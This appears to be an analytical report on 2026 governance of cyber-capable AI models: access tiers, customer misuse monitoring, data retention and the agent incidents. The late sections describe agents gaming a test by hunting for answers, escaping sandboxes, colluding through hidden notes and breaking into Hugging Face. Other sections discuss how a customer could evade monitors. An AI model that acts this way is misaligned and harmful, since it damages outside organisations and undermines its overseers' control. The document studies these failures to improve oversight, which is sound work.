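Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the government lifted the restrictions by June 30. It cleared Fable 5 for wider release but let Mythos 5 return only to a limited group of approved American organisations. Ten days before the order, Anthropic had been admitting organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing. The order named only the two new models, so these organisations could presumably keep using the older Mythos Preview, but they had to wait for Mythos 5.

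Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous, because a rule based on it can exclude a careful Canadian water company and admit an American criminal. It is also hard for a developer to check when its customer employs people from many countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls on the nationality of users.

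In May, the administration had considered a milder measure that would have given defenders a head start without restricting customers' access. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, President Trump was due to sign an executive order that would have let the government tell critical institutions, before an AI model's public release, about vulnerabilities the model had found. The signing was reportedly put off at the last minute because Trump and the technology industry objected.

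### The two programmes become alike

On October 6 Anthropic opened Mythos to many more security professionals through an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and moved existing Glasswing members into the highest tier. By December 2026 its program looked much like OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit on users in an organisation |
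| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration tests, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | 25 users; the US government helps to review applications |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, code review | Fewer refusals on some general models; no specialised cyber models |
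| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration tests, writing exploits | The newest specialised model, GPT‑6 Cyber, needs separate approval |

Anthropic is now more open than OpenAI to independent bug hunters. They can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. At OpenAI they can apply only for Daybreak Blue, which keeps the standard safeguards on GPT‑6 Astra, the company's flagship model. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

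Access to the higher tiers requires more evidence and takes longer. A company's own red team, for instance, has to prove that its employer runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to review applications for Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

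Both companies also limit the damage that a careless approved customer can do. If an organisation exceeds the number of users allowed in Anthropic's top two tiers, all of its API workspaces lose the additional permissions until it is back under the limit. Those tiers don't allow ordinary API keys, which are easy to steal and copy, and Defense Access stops allowing them on December 15. OpenAI keeps Daybreak off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects, and API requests to GPT‑6 Cyber must come from approved internet addresses. These measures make a leak from each customer less likely, which becomes more important as the number of customers grows from dozens to thousands.

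### How long can a head start last?

All this effort gains only a limited amount of time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. The British AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Mythos Preview was announced on April 7, so these estimates would put an open-weight equivalent between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic expected a longer lead, predicting in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027.

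An average lag doesn't reliably predict the lag for any one model. Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than usual, so competitors may take longer than average to match it. An open-weight model can also do well on tests and still be worse at breaking into real systems. But criminals don't need a full equivalent, because a model that finds half as many flaws could still find plenty in unpatched software.

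Patching is much too slow to finish within a lead this short. Based on the share of findings confirmed so far, Anthropic expected Mythos Preview's existing reports to include nearly 3,900 real open-source flaws of high or critical severity. If maintainers kept patching 75 every six weeks or so, they would need more than six years. At ten times that speed they would need about eight months, still slightly longer than the upper end of the British estimate. The early patching rate was probably unusually low, but Anthropic was also still finding more flaws.

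Containment also weakened as Anthropic's own generally available models improved. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, on a test of rediscovering 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers but was selling Opus 5.5, with safeguards, to everyone.

The newest restricted model still has a lead. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, and Anthropic says an unnamed security firm told it that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. At least one of those models found each of the rest, so restricting Mythos 5.2 denies attackers a fairly small advantage in finding flaws. The restriction on writing exploits probably matters more, because writing a working exploit is the step that takes an attacker the most skill.

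### Who should get access?

Anthropic argues for slow access because it thinks attackers would gain more than defenders from a sudden general release. In May it argued that a model like Mythos without strong safeguards would let almost anyone exploit flawed software cheaply. An attacker needs only one flaw and can act at once, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch and get millions of people to install it. On average, a serious bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch, and installation takes longer. This argument supports a delay of some months after a large jump in ability, as long as defenders use the time well. It doesn't support an indefinite restriction, which Anthropic never asked for.

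OpenAI argues that there are too many defenders for a company to choose them one by one, so it should verify identities and admit people widely. In practice, OpenAI has been more cautious. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, quotes a TechCrunch headline from spring 2026 about OpenAI restricting its own cyber model after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos. Daybreak Red is also closed to individual applicants, so the people with the least access to expensive security tools can't get the most useful version.

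Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the Trump White House on AI, favours distributing these capabilities broadly. The patching figures are the best evidence for this view. If too few people are available to fix code, the obvious remedy is to give good tools to everyone who owns code, and Claude Security's customers quickly used a model on general sale. But the figures support wide access to tools for finding and fixing flaws, and are little evidence for wide access to tools for writing exploits. A company can repair most vulnerabilities without a working attack. Penetration testers do need one, but there are few enough testers to vet.

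Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that governments will be tempted to lock down the most capable models. The June order fits his argument well. Officials acted within days of Fable 5's launch, apparently because of one narrow jailbreak, and blocked all foreigners because nationality was the distinction export controls allowed them to make. But the government reversed its decision in under three weeks, and by October Anthropic was offering Mythos to individual applicants. Officials also face opposing pressure from companies that want to sell the models and agencies that want to use them.

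Another objection is that a private company shouldn't decide who gets to defend themselves. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that some critics saw the restriction as a way to make Anthropic's technology seem indispensable to customers. It also notes that the June expansion came a day after the company filed confidentially to go public. The restriction surely was good publicity, but the danger was real enough, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

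The complaint about dependence is harder to answer. Canada's cyber agency got access because an American company chose to give it, and the June order showed that Washington could take such access away within hours. The approved users are also not all defenders. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. A foreign electricity company that applies for Specialized Access must accept a review involving a government that may be using the same model to break into foreign networks.

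Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. In December Anthropic was still deciding on applications itself, with the US government involved at the top tier, and its terms allowed it to withdraw access at its sole discretion.

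## What monitoring of paying customers caught, and what customers accepted

Most customers never apply for a vetted tier. If one of them gets around the blocking and obtains harmful help, the developer has to rely on monitoring to find out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models, and these reports are the main public evidence of how well monitoring works on a live service.

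### Thirty targets and ten days of bans

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them.

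The attackers told Claude it was working for a security firm on a defensive test, and they split the attack into steps that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people making four to six important decisions per target. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained working passwords when they didn't work.

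Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared what it learned with the authorities. But it didn't publish the signal that revealed the group or the date of the first attack, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. Detection came too late for the organisations that the group had already broken into, though it may have saved others. The high rate of requests may have made this group conspicuous, in which case a more patient group could make itself harder to detect by sending requests more slowly.

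Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a Chinese hacker or group that used Claude for about nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecoms companies, government databases and other targets. The same report describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts, built a classifier for this kind of attack and passed technical details to other companies. Nobody announced an arrest, so the only publicly known penalty was the loss of the accounts.

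Attackers have since divided the work further. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes a campaign against roughly 50 organisations. In that campaign, one AI agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials across sessions.

### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Some customers misuse a model by distilling it, which means collecting a large number of its answers and training their own model on them. The copy can acquire some of the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. Distillation campaigns also show how many false accounts a determined customer can open.

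In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated users. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which wouldn't be unusual for a busy programmer.

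Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and says it caught that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could therefore watch the campaign in progress, and when it launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic detected the campaign much too late to prevent the copying. It again closed accounts and shared technical details, and it also publicly named the companies. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Anthropic hasn't released the records that would let anyone check them.

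Google described a faster detection the same month. Someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and reduced what the attacker could learn. So many prompts of one kind should be easier to recognise than an attack spread over thousands of ordinary-looking accounts.

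### How many did they miss?

Threat reports give the number of misusers a developer caught, but estimating p in Becker's condition, the share caught, also requires the number it missed. A developer that bans 100 groups might have found nearly all the groups misusing its product or one in fifty. A rise in bans could mean better monitoring or more misuse. The published detection delays are also biased downwards, because they leave out attackers who are still active or who finished unnoticed.

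Outside investigations could help give a rough estimate of the total number of attacks, including those that monitoring missed. Suppose monitoring catches 40 attacks in a year. Investigators hired by victims trace 10 attacks to the same model, and 4 of these are among the 40. Monitoring therefore caught 40% of the attacks that the investigators found. If it caught the same share of all attacks, the total was about 100. This estimate would be too low if careless attackers are easier for everyone to find. It would still be much more informative than a list of bans, but none of the three developers appears to publish the figures needed to make it.

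Bans are even weaker evidence of deterrence. Threat reports cover only people who tried to misuse the model despite the risk of detection, so they leave out anyone that risk deterred.

There is some evidence that people get around bans by using other accounts. Anthropic found that when it banned an account in a proxy network, another took its place. OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia in June 2025 over conversations about violence, but didn't tell the police. After this person carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, OpenAI discovered a second account that its checks for returning users had missed. Someone banned over hacking or biology could open a second account in the same way, though this case involved neither.

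Users who are refused can also carry on without the model. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI learned of this because the user still had an account. Developers therefore sometimes have a reason to watch a misuser before closing the account, although this is hard to justify if the delay lets the misuser attack someone else.

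### Thirty days of records

All of this detection requires records to examine. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability. Anthropic argued that its classifiers can detect state espionage and data extortion only by comparing many requests. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to allow storage for at least part of their account or do without the new models. It didn't affect people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

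By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the records. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted everything else after 30 days, unless the law required the company to keep it.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep a chat for up to two years if an automated system flags it, whatever the customer's arrangement, including zero data retention. This preserves evidence of a single blatantly harmful request, but not of an attack split into 500 innocent-looking ones, because the system discards each of them before anyone has a reason to flag it.

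Many customers found the data retention requirement unacceptable. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its clients, change its contracts and satisfy its own rules on storage and auditing. Some companies also handle material that only certain people may read, such as legally privileged documents or drug safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance that these companies' own staff have. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that even Microsoft, which sells Anthropic's models on its cloud, restricted its own employees' use of them.

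Anthropic had predicted in a company report that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero ...", and that the risk to its business would be greater if competitors didn't follow (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). OpenAI didn't follow, and on August 19 it previewed a way to monitor patterns of use without keeping customers' data, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented as an alternative to Anthropic's rule.

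Thirteen days later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI's move may have affected the timing, but it can't explain the whole change. Anthropic says it developed the design with more than 100 customers, which would be difficult to do in 13 days, and Bloomberg had reported in August that the work was under way.

Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention until the new system was ready. Its public beta opened on November 23. For almost 12 weeks, about as long as the June rule had applied to them, these customers could use the models without the monitoring across requests that Anthropic had considered necessary, though classifiers still screened individual requests. No misuse by these customers has become public, but Anthropic was also least able to detect it during this period.

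From the start, the June rule did not cover Anthropic's latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. By autumn, a customer with zero data retention could therefore use Opus 5.5 with blocking as the only safeguard, even though it was about as good as Mythos 5.1 at finding flaws.

### A bank sets up Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

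Suppose a bank wants to use Fable 5.2. It first creates a storage area in its own account at Amazon or Google. The bank decides who may open this area, holds the encryption keys and keeps a log of every access.

When an employee sends a request, the usual classifiers still screen it and may block it. The system then writes an encrypted record to the bank's storage and deletes the temporary copy. The record can contain the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the records are in a protected format that even the bank's own staff can't read directly.

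The bank has to keep the records for 30 days, and Anthropic's software searches them for patterns that suggest attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, or agents going beyond what their users intended. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, described occasional 15-minute scans. If the bank buys the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, Amazon or Google runs the software, and the data stays on that company's cloud.

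Anthropic calls the analysed period a rolling window. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out in September that the company hadn't revealed the window's length, which determines how slowly an attacker would have to work to stay hidden. If the bank keeps records for only the required 30 days, the window can't be longer than that, and an attacker who spread his work evenly over two months would never have more than half of it on record at once.

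If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case (unrelated to the safety case that Clymer and colleagues wrote for an imaginary developer). The alert gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the conversations concerned, but none of their text. The bank's security team can retrieve it from storage or receive it automatically with its other security alerts.

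Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the team then reviews the flagged conversations and tells Anthropic what it found. Since the stored records are sealed, the team presumably looks up the identifiers in the bank's own logs. A customer without its own logs might find it much harder to tell whether an alert is a false positive.

In September Anthropic mentioned only alerts sent to the customer. Turow said at the launch that Anthropic would also receive an alert, without access to the related conversations. This is considerably better than NSO's arrangement, in which the seller often depended on outsiders to learn of problems. Anthropic will at least know that a customer has an unresolved alert about, for example, offensive hacking, and can ask for an explanation.

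### OpenAI keeps the right to look

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works similarly. Customers with zero data retention keep the content in storage they control and get the full alert. OpenAI decides whether to act based only on the category and severity. A customer who thinks OpenAI made a mistake can appeal and choose to share the relevant conversations.

OpenAI also reserves two exceptions to zero data retention, which it can apply to certain models by notifying the customer. Under the milder one, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted form, but its staff don't read it unless the law requires them to. Under the other, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and have people read it, when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk.

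| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule, when buying directly from Anthropic | Anthropic's systems | Approved reviewers at Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | The customer's reviewers |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
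| OpenAI's Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's systems, encrypted | No one at OpenAI unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI's systems | OpenAI's reviewers |

Both companies were offering these systems by December, though Anthropic's was still in beta. Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on December 4 as one of three ways to handle data on its API. The beta had opened on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft's was to follow. Organisations have to apply, and completing the form doesn't guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

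OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. By November 23, its developer documentation listed the system as an available option and referred customers to a set-up guide and a technical paper. Neither company appears to have published how many customers use its system or what share of test attacks it catches.

OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model is processing them. Any monitor would then have to run inside the same protected system, and OpenAI would have to rely on the monitor's output without being able to see the text it examined.

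### What the customers agreed to

Customers accepted that software would analyse their conversations and that someone would keep the records for 30 days, but they refused to let the developer hold the records or have its employees read them. Their objections were therefore narrower than the dispute over zero data retention suggested. Large companies already monitor their employees, and they told Anthropic they wanted help monitoring AI agents.

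To keep that control, customers also accepted some expense, extra work and the loss of some features. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and have to investigate the alerts themselves. They can't start new batch jobs, which process many requests together at a lower priority. If they use their own encryption key, they also lose a feature that forces the most capable models to answer in a fixed format.

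The system doesn't cover some other features, such as uploaded files and the agents that Anthropic hosts. Anthropic stores the data from those features under its usual rules, so the gap limits the customer's privacy more than it limits Anthropic's monitoring. A company that wanted no records outside its own control would have to avoid those features.

This evidence is about large companies with security teams. The 100 or so customers that Anthropic consulted included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. They volunteered to help design the system, so they were probably more willing than average to accept monitoring. Nobody has published how many customers refused to use Fable because of the June rule, or how many still refuse.

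Customers with less bargaining power got less privacy. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June rule still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise plans, so Anthropic can store their conversations and review the flagged ones. Treating the two groups differently is reasonable if a large bank is less likely than an anonymous subscriber to be planning an attack. But paying for an enterprise contract wouldn't be enough to justify giving a new company the same privacy as the bank.

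### Stolen keys and disobedient agents

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should work best when someone steals an honest customer's access. The thief's requests might look normal one at a time but differ from the customer's usual work. The customer can then ask the employee whose key was used, which Anthropic couldn't easily do. The customer can also cancel the key and check what else the thief accessed.

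The system should also help if an employee misuses the model, unless that employee reviews the alerts. A thief who has broken into the security team's accounts could read the alerts and perhaps close the case as a false alarm. The second alert, which goes to Anthropic, helps here because Anthropic can telephone a senior person at the customer if it sees that someone has dismissed six hacking alerts in a week.

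When an agent goes beyond its instructions, the customer is again the best one to alert, because it knows what it asked for and can stop the agent. Suppose a bank's agent can't access a database it needs and starts exploiting a flaw to get in. A single command might look like ordinary maintenance, but the sequence of commands would show an agent trying to get around a restriction.

However, an occasional scan may not find this for some time, so the alert would mainly help the bank limit the damage and find out whether the same thing had happened before. Preventing the harm would still take blocking or sandboxing.

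### When the customer is the attacker

Suppose a criminal group sets up a software company, passes the eligibility check and uses Fable to prepare attacks. The monitoring software flags a pattern of offensive hacking and alerts the company's security team, which belongs to the group. The group learns that Anthropic has detected it, what kind of harm was flagged and which conversations triggered the alert. It could then change its methods until the alerts stop. To prevent this kind of evasion, WhatsApp refused to reveal how it identified NSO's accounts, but here the developer's system gives the attacker some information of this kind.

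Anthropic gets an alert too. If it asks for an explanation, the group can claim it was doing an authorised penetration test and attach a forged contract, and Anthropic has no conversation to check the claim against. It can still suspend the customer, but it has to base that decision on an alert whose false-positive rate it hasn't published.

Suppose that 1,000 companies use the system and one is a front for criminals. In a given month, the software flags the front with 90% probability and each honest company with 1% probability, so it will flag about 10 honest companies and probably the front. A reviewer who could read the conversations might clear most of the honest companies in a day. Without the conversations, Anthropic has to either suspend all the flagged companies or take their word that they are honest, unless it has another way to identify the front.

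Anthropic might notice that the front company keeps triggering alerts after promising to stop, or that its explanations don't fit its registered business. Anthropic could also require the customer to hand over the flagged conversations before restoring access. That would let an honest company prove its innocence and force a front to produce convincing fakes. Honest customers would bear the burden of proof, though, and some may be legally unable to share the conversations. A third party with the right clearances could read them instead, but neither company's design provides for one.

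OpenAI's Safety Retention goes further, since OpenAI can start reading a suspect's flagged conversations without the suspect's agreement. But OpenAI promises in its documentation to notify affected customers in writing beforehand. An attacker who receives this notice will probably abandon the account, which helps, but he will keep any exploits he already has and will have a chance to destroy evidence. Banks don't tell customers when they file suspicious-activity reports about them, because doing so could ruin an investigation.

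Records stored under the customer's control are also a poor source of evidence against that customer. The sealed format should make them hard to alter convincingly, but the owner of a cloud account can usually delete its contents or withdraw permission to decrypt them. The developer may notice that the records are gone and cut the customer off, but neither the developer nor the police can recover them. Under the June rule, the records would have been on Anthropic's systems or a cloud provider's, where the attacker couldn't reach them.

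Attackers who use several front companies would be even harder to find. If Anthropic's software examines each customer's storage separately, as the design suggests, it can't compare requests from different companies the way Brown and colleagues' monitor compared accounts. Anthropic could compare alerts from two companies, but only if each company's part of the attack was suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

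So eligibility matters much more than it would if the developer could read flagged conversations. Wells Fargo, which helped design Anthropic's system, is a closely regulated bank whose well-known name and offices would make it easy to hold responsible. It is very unlikely to be a front for hackers, and its main risks are stolen keys, dishonest employees and misbehaving agents, which the system handles fairly well. A two-year-old company with a rented address could more plausibly be a front. Before giving such a company the same privacy, a developer would need either to vet it more strictly or to have someone else read the flagged conversations without warning the customer first.

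## How long the 2026 agent incidents went unnoticed

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and the developers often took days or months to find out. These delays occurred even though no privacy contract limits what a developer can see when it tests its own models. The developer also knows what each agent is supposed to do, keeps the records and can stop the work at any time.

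| What happened | Date | When the developer noticed | When the developer told others | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | By July 30 | July 30 (public) | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data | May 13 | Part of it by August, the rest in September | August (part, in public); September (the rest, to Hugging Face) | An outside researcher found the probing |
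| OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website, reportedly the Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 (Australian government) | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents took over a service inside its research network | June 26 | First alert June 27; takeover recognised July 5 | July 6 (the service's maker, about the flaw) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Alert July 19; connection found July 20 | July 20 (Hugging Face); July 21 (public) | Hugging Face |
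| An OpenAI model in training reached the internet | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | By September 25 (public) | OpenAI |

### Three warnings before the break-in

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI published a detailed timeline in August. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working exploits. They were supposed to work in a sandbox with no internet access. They looked for the answers instead of solving the exercises, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

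OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In May, agents on separate tasks began leaving notes for each other on an internal service meant only to supply software packages. By May 26, some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours around that time.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents kept going until the service crashed late on July 4. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and let the cyber tests resume on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet realise that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

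The rebuilt service kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. They reached it again just after midnight on July 8 (UTC), and early on July 11 they obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon they ran their first commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator access across several clusters of machines.

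OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 on July 19, more than eight days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's data. The internal team had noticed the behaviour 54 days earlier, in May, and the first security alert had come 22 days earlier. The new alert concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's own network, not the Hugging Face breach. Responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created an administrator account.

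### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face noticed much sooner. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. The attack ended on July 13, so Hugging Face probably detected it around July 11, about the day it began.

Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it. It announced on July 16 that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether its own data was affected.

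On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which made OpenAI realise that the two companies were investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) announced the attack publicly the next day. By OpenAI's dates, its confirmation came nine days after the intrusion, close to the Journal's count of roughly ten.

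Hugging Face had good evidence of an attack but no suspect, and OpenAI didn't know about the attack even though the suspect was in its own records. The same is likely to happen when a paying customer attacks someone. A victim who can quickly send traces of an attack to every major developer might get an answer within hours, but only if the developer has records to search, which it usually wouldn't under zero data retention.

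Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the agents' behaviour, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13. That period excludes all three early warnings and the week in which OpenAI failed to notice the break-in. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of why detection took so long. That account is fairly damaging to OpenAI, which makes it more believable, but it doesn't show whether the company found every warning it had missed.

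### What outsiders found later

OpenAI hadn't found everything by August. Its report mentioned that on May 13 an agent had used someone else's Hugging Face credential to look for a file. In September, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that agents had also taken over two accounts that day and sent strangely formatted files to Hugging Face's servers (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing for ways in, but found no sign that the agents had got in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings.

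Wiedermann-Moeller argues, probably correctly, that catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack. But according to OpenAI's own timeline, someone at the company did notice related behaviour in May, and this didn't prevent the attack because nobody stopped the work that was causing the behaviour.

Outsiders also linked OpenAI's agents to an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and to the takeover of a disused German wiki, where agents left messages for each other. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had reported them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents scoped out Hugging Face* concludes that the company tends to be the last to find out about such incidents.

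In the Australian case, the reported dates put OpenAI's warning to the government 84 days after the event, and OpenAI knew about the event for at least the last ten of those days. Better monitoring would have helped OpenAI discover the event sooner, but only a decision to tell the victim, or a legal duty to report incidents, would have shortened the time between discovery and warning.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". His total depends heavily on what counts as an incident. If most of the 80 were minor events that OpenAI caught itself, they might be evidence that its monitoring had improved.

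Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause, as configuration errors had left a route to the internet open. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* contrasts such cases with those in which models exploited flaws to escape. Anthropic's models had instructions describing the exercise as a simulation, so they may have treated the real companies they attacked as part of it. Somebody checking the network connections before the tests began could have found the mistake, but nobody did. The earliest incident dates from April, so the mistake went unnoticed for up to three or four months.

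### OpenAI's lesson from its failed sandbox

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, concludes that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to control very capable models. OpenAI now combines sandboxing with alignment (training models to behave as intended), blocking and monitoring. How much the company relies on each depends on who is using the model and what the model can reach.

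During research, OpenAI still relies heavily on sandboxing. Frontier models no longer train with live internet access, and several separate barriers limit what they can reach. Once OpenAI's employees start using a model, it may have access to the internet and the company's code and internal messages. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's post. For customers, OpenAI adds blocking and instructs the model to stay within its task. It also recommends an "auto-review" mode in which another model checks risky actions before an agent takes them.

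OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. Since August, classifiers have examined the model's internal activity at every token and passed anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). On June 27 the default was to continue, and the test kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it.

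The final step is a system called Control Room. The software running a research model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces any output. Staff or an automated monitor can withdraw that permission, which stops the model within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it works again, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* in the Russian outlet The Insider.

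If all of this works as planned, OpenAI should stop a serious incident about an hour after the monitor first detects it. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took about eleven and a half hours to go from accessing Hugging Face's data to running commands on its servers. It might not be for a faster model, or for one that already has the passwords it needs.

Some evidence suggests that the new system works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July records through it. The monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like, so this was an easy test. The agents had first reached the internet about three days before the break-in, so OpenAI presumably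 counted the 30 minutes from a later escape.

The September case is better evidence, because the monitor had to detect something new. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

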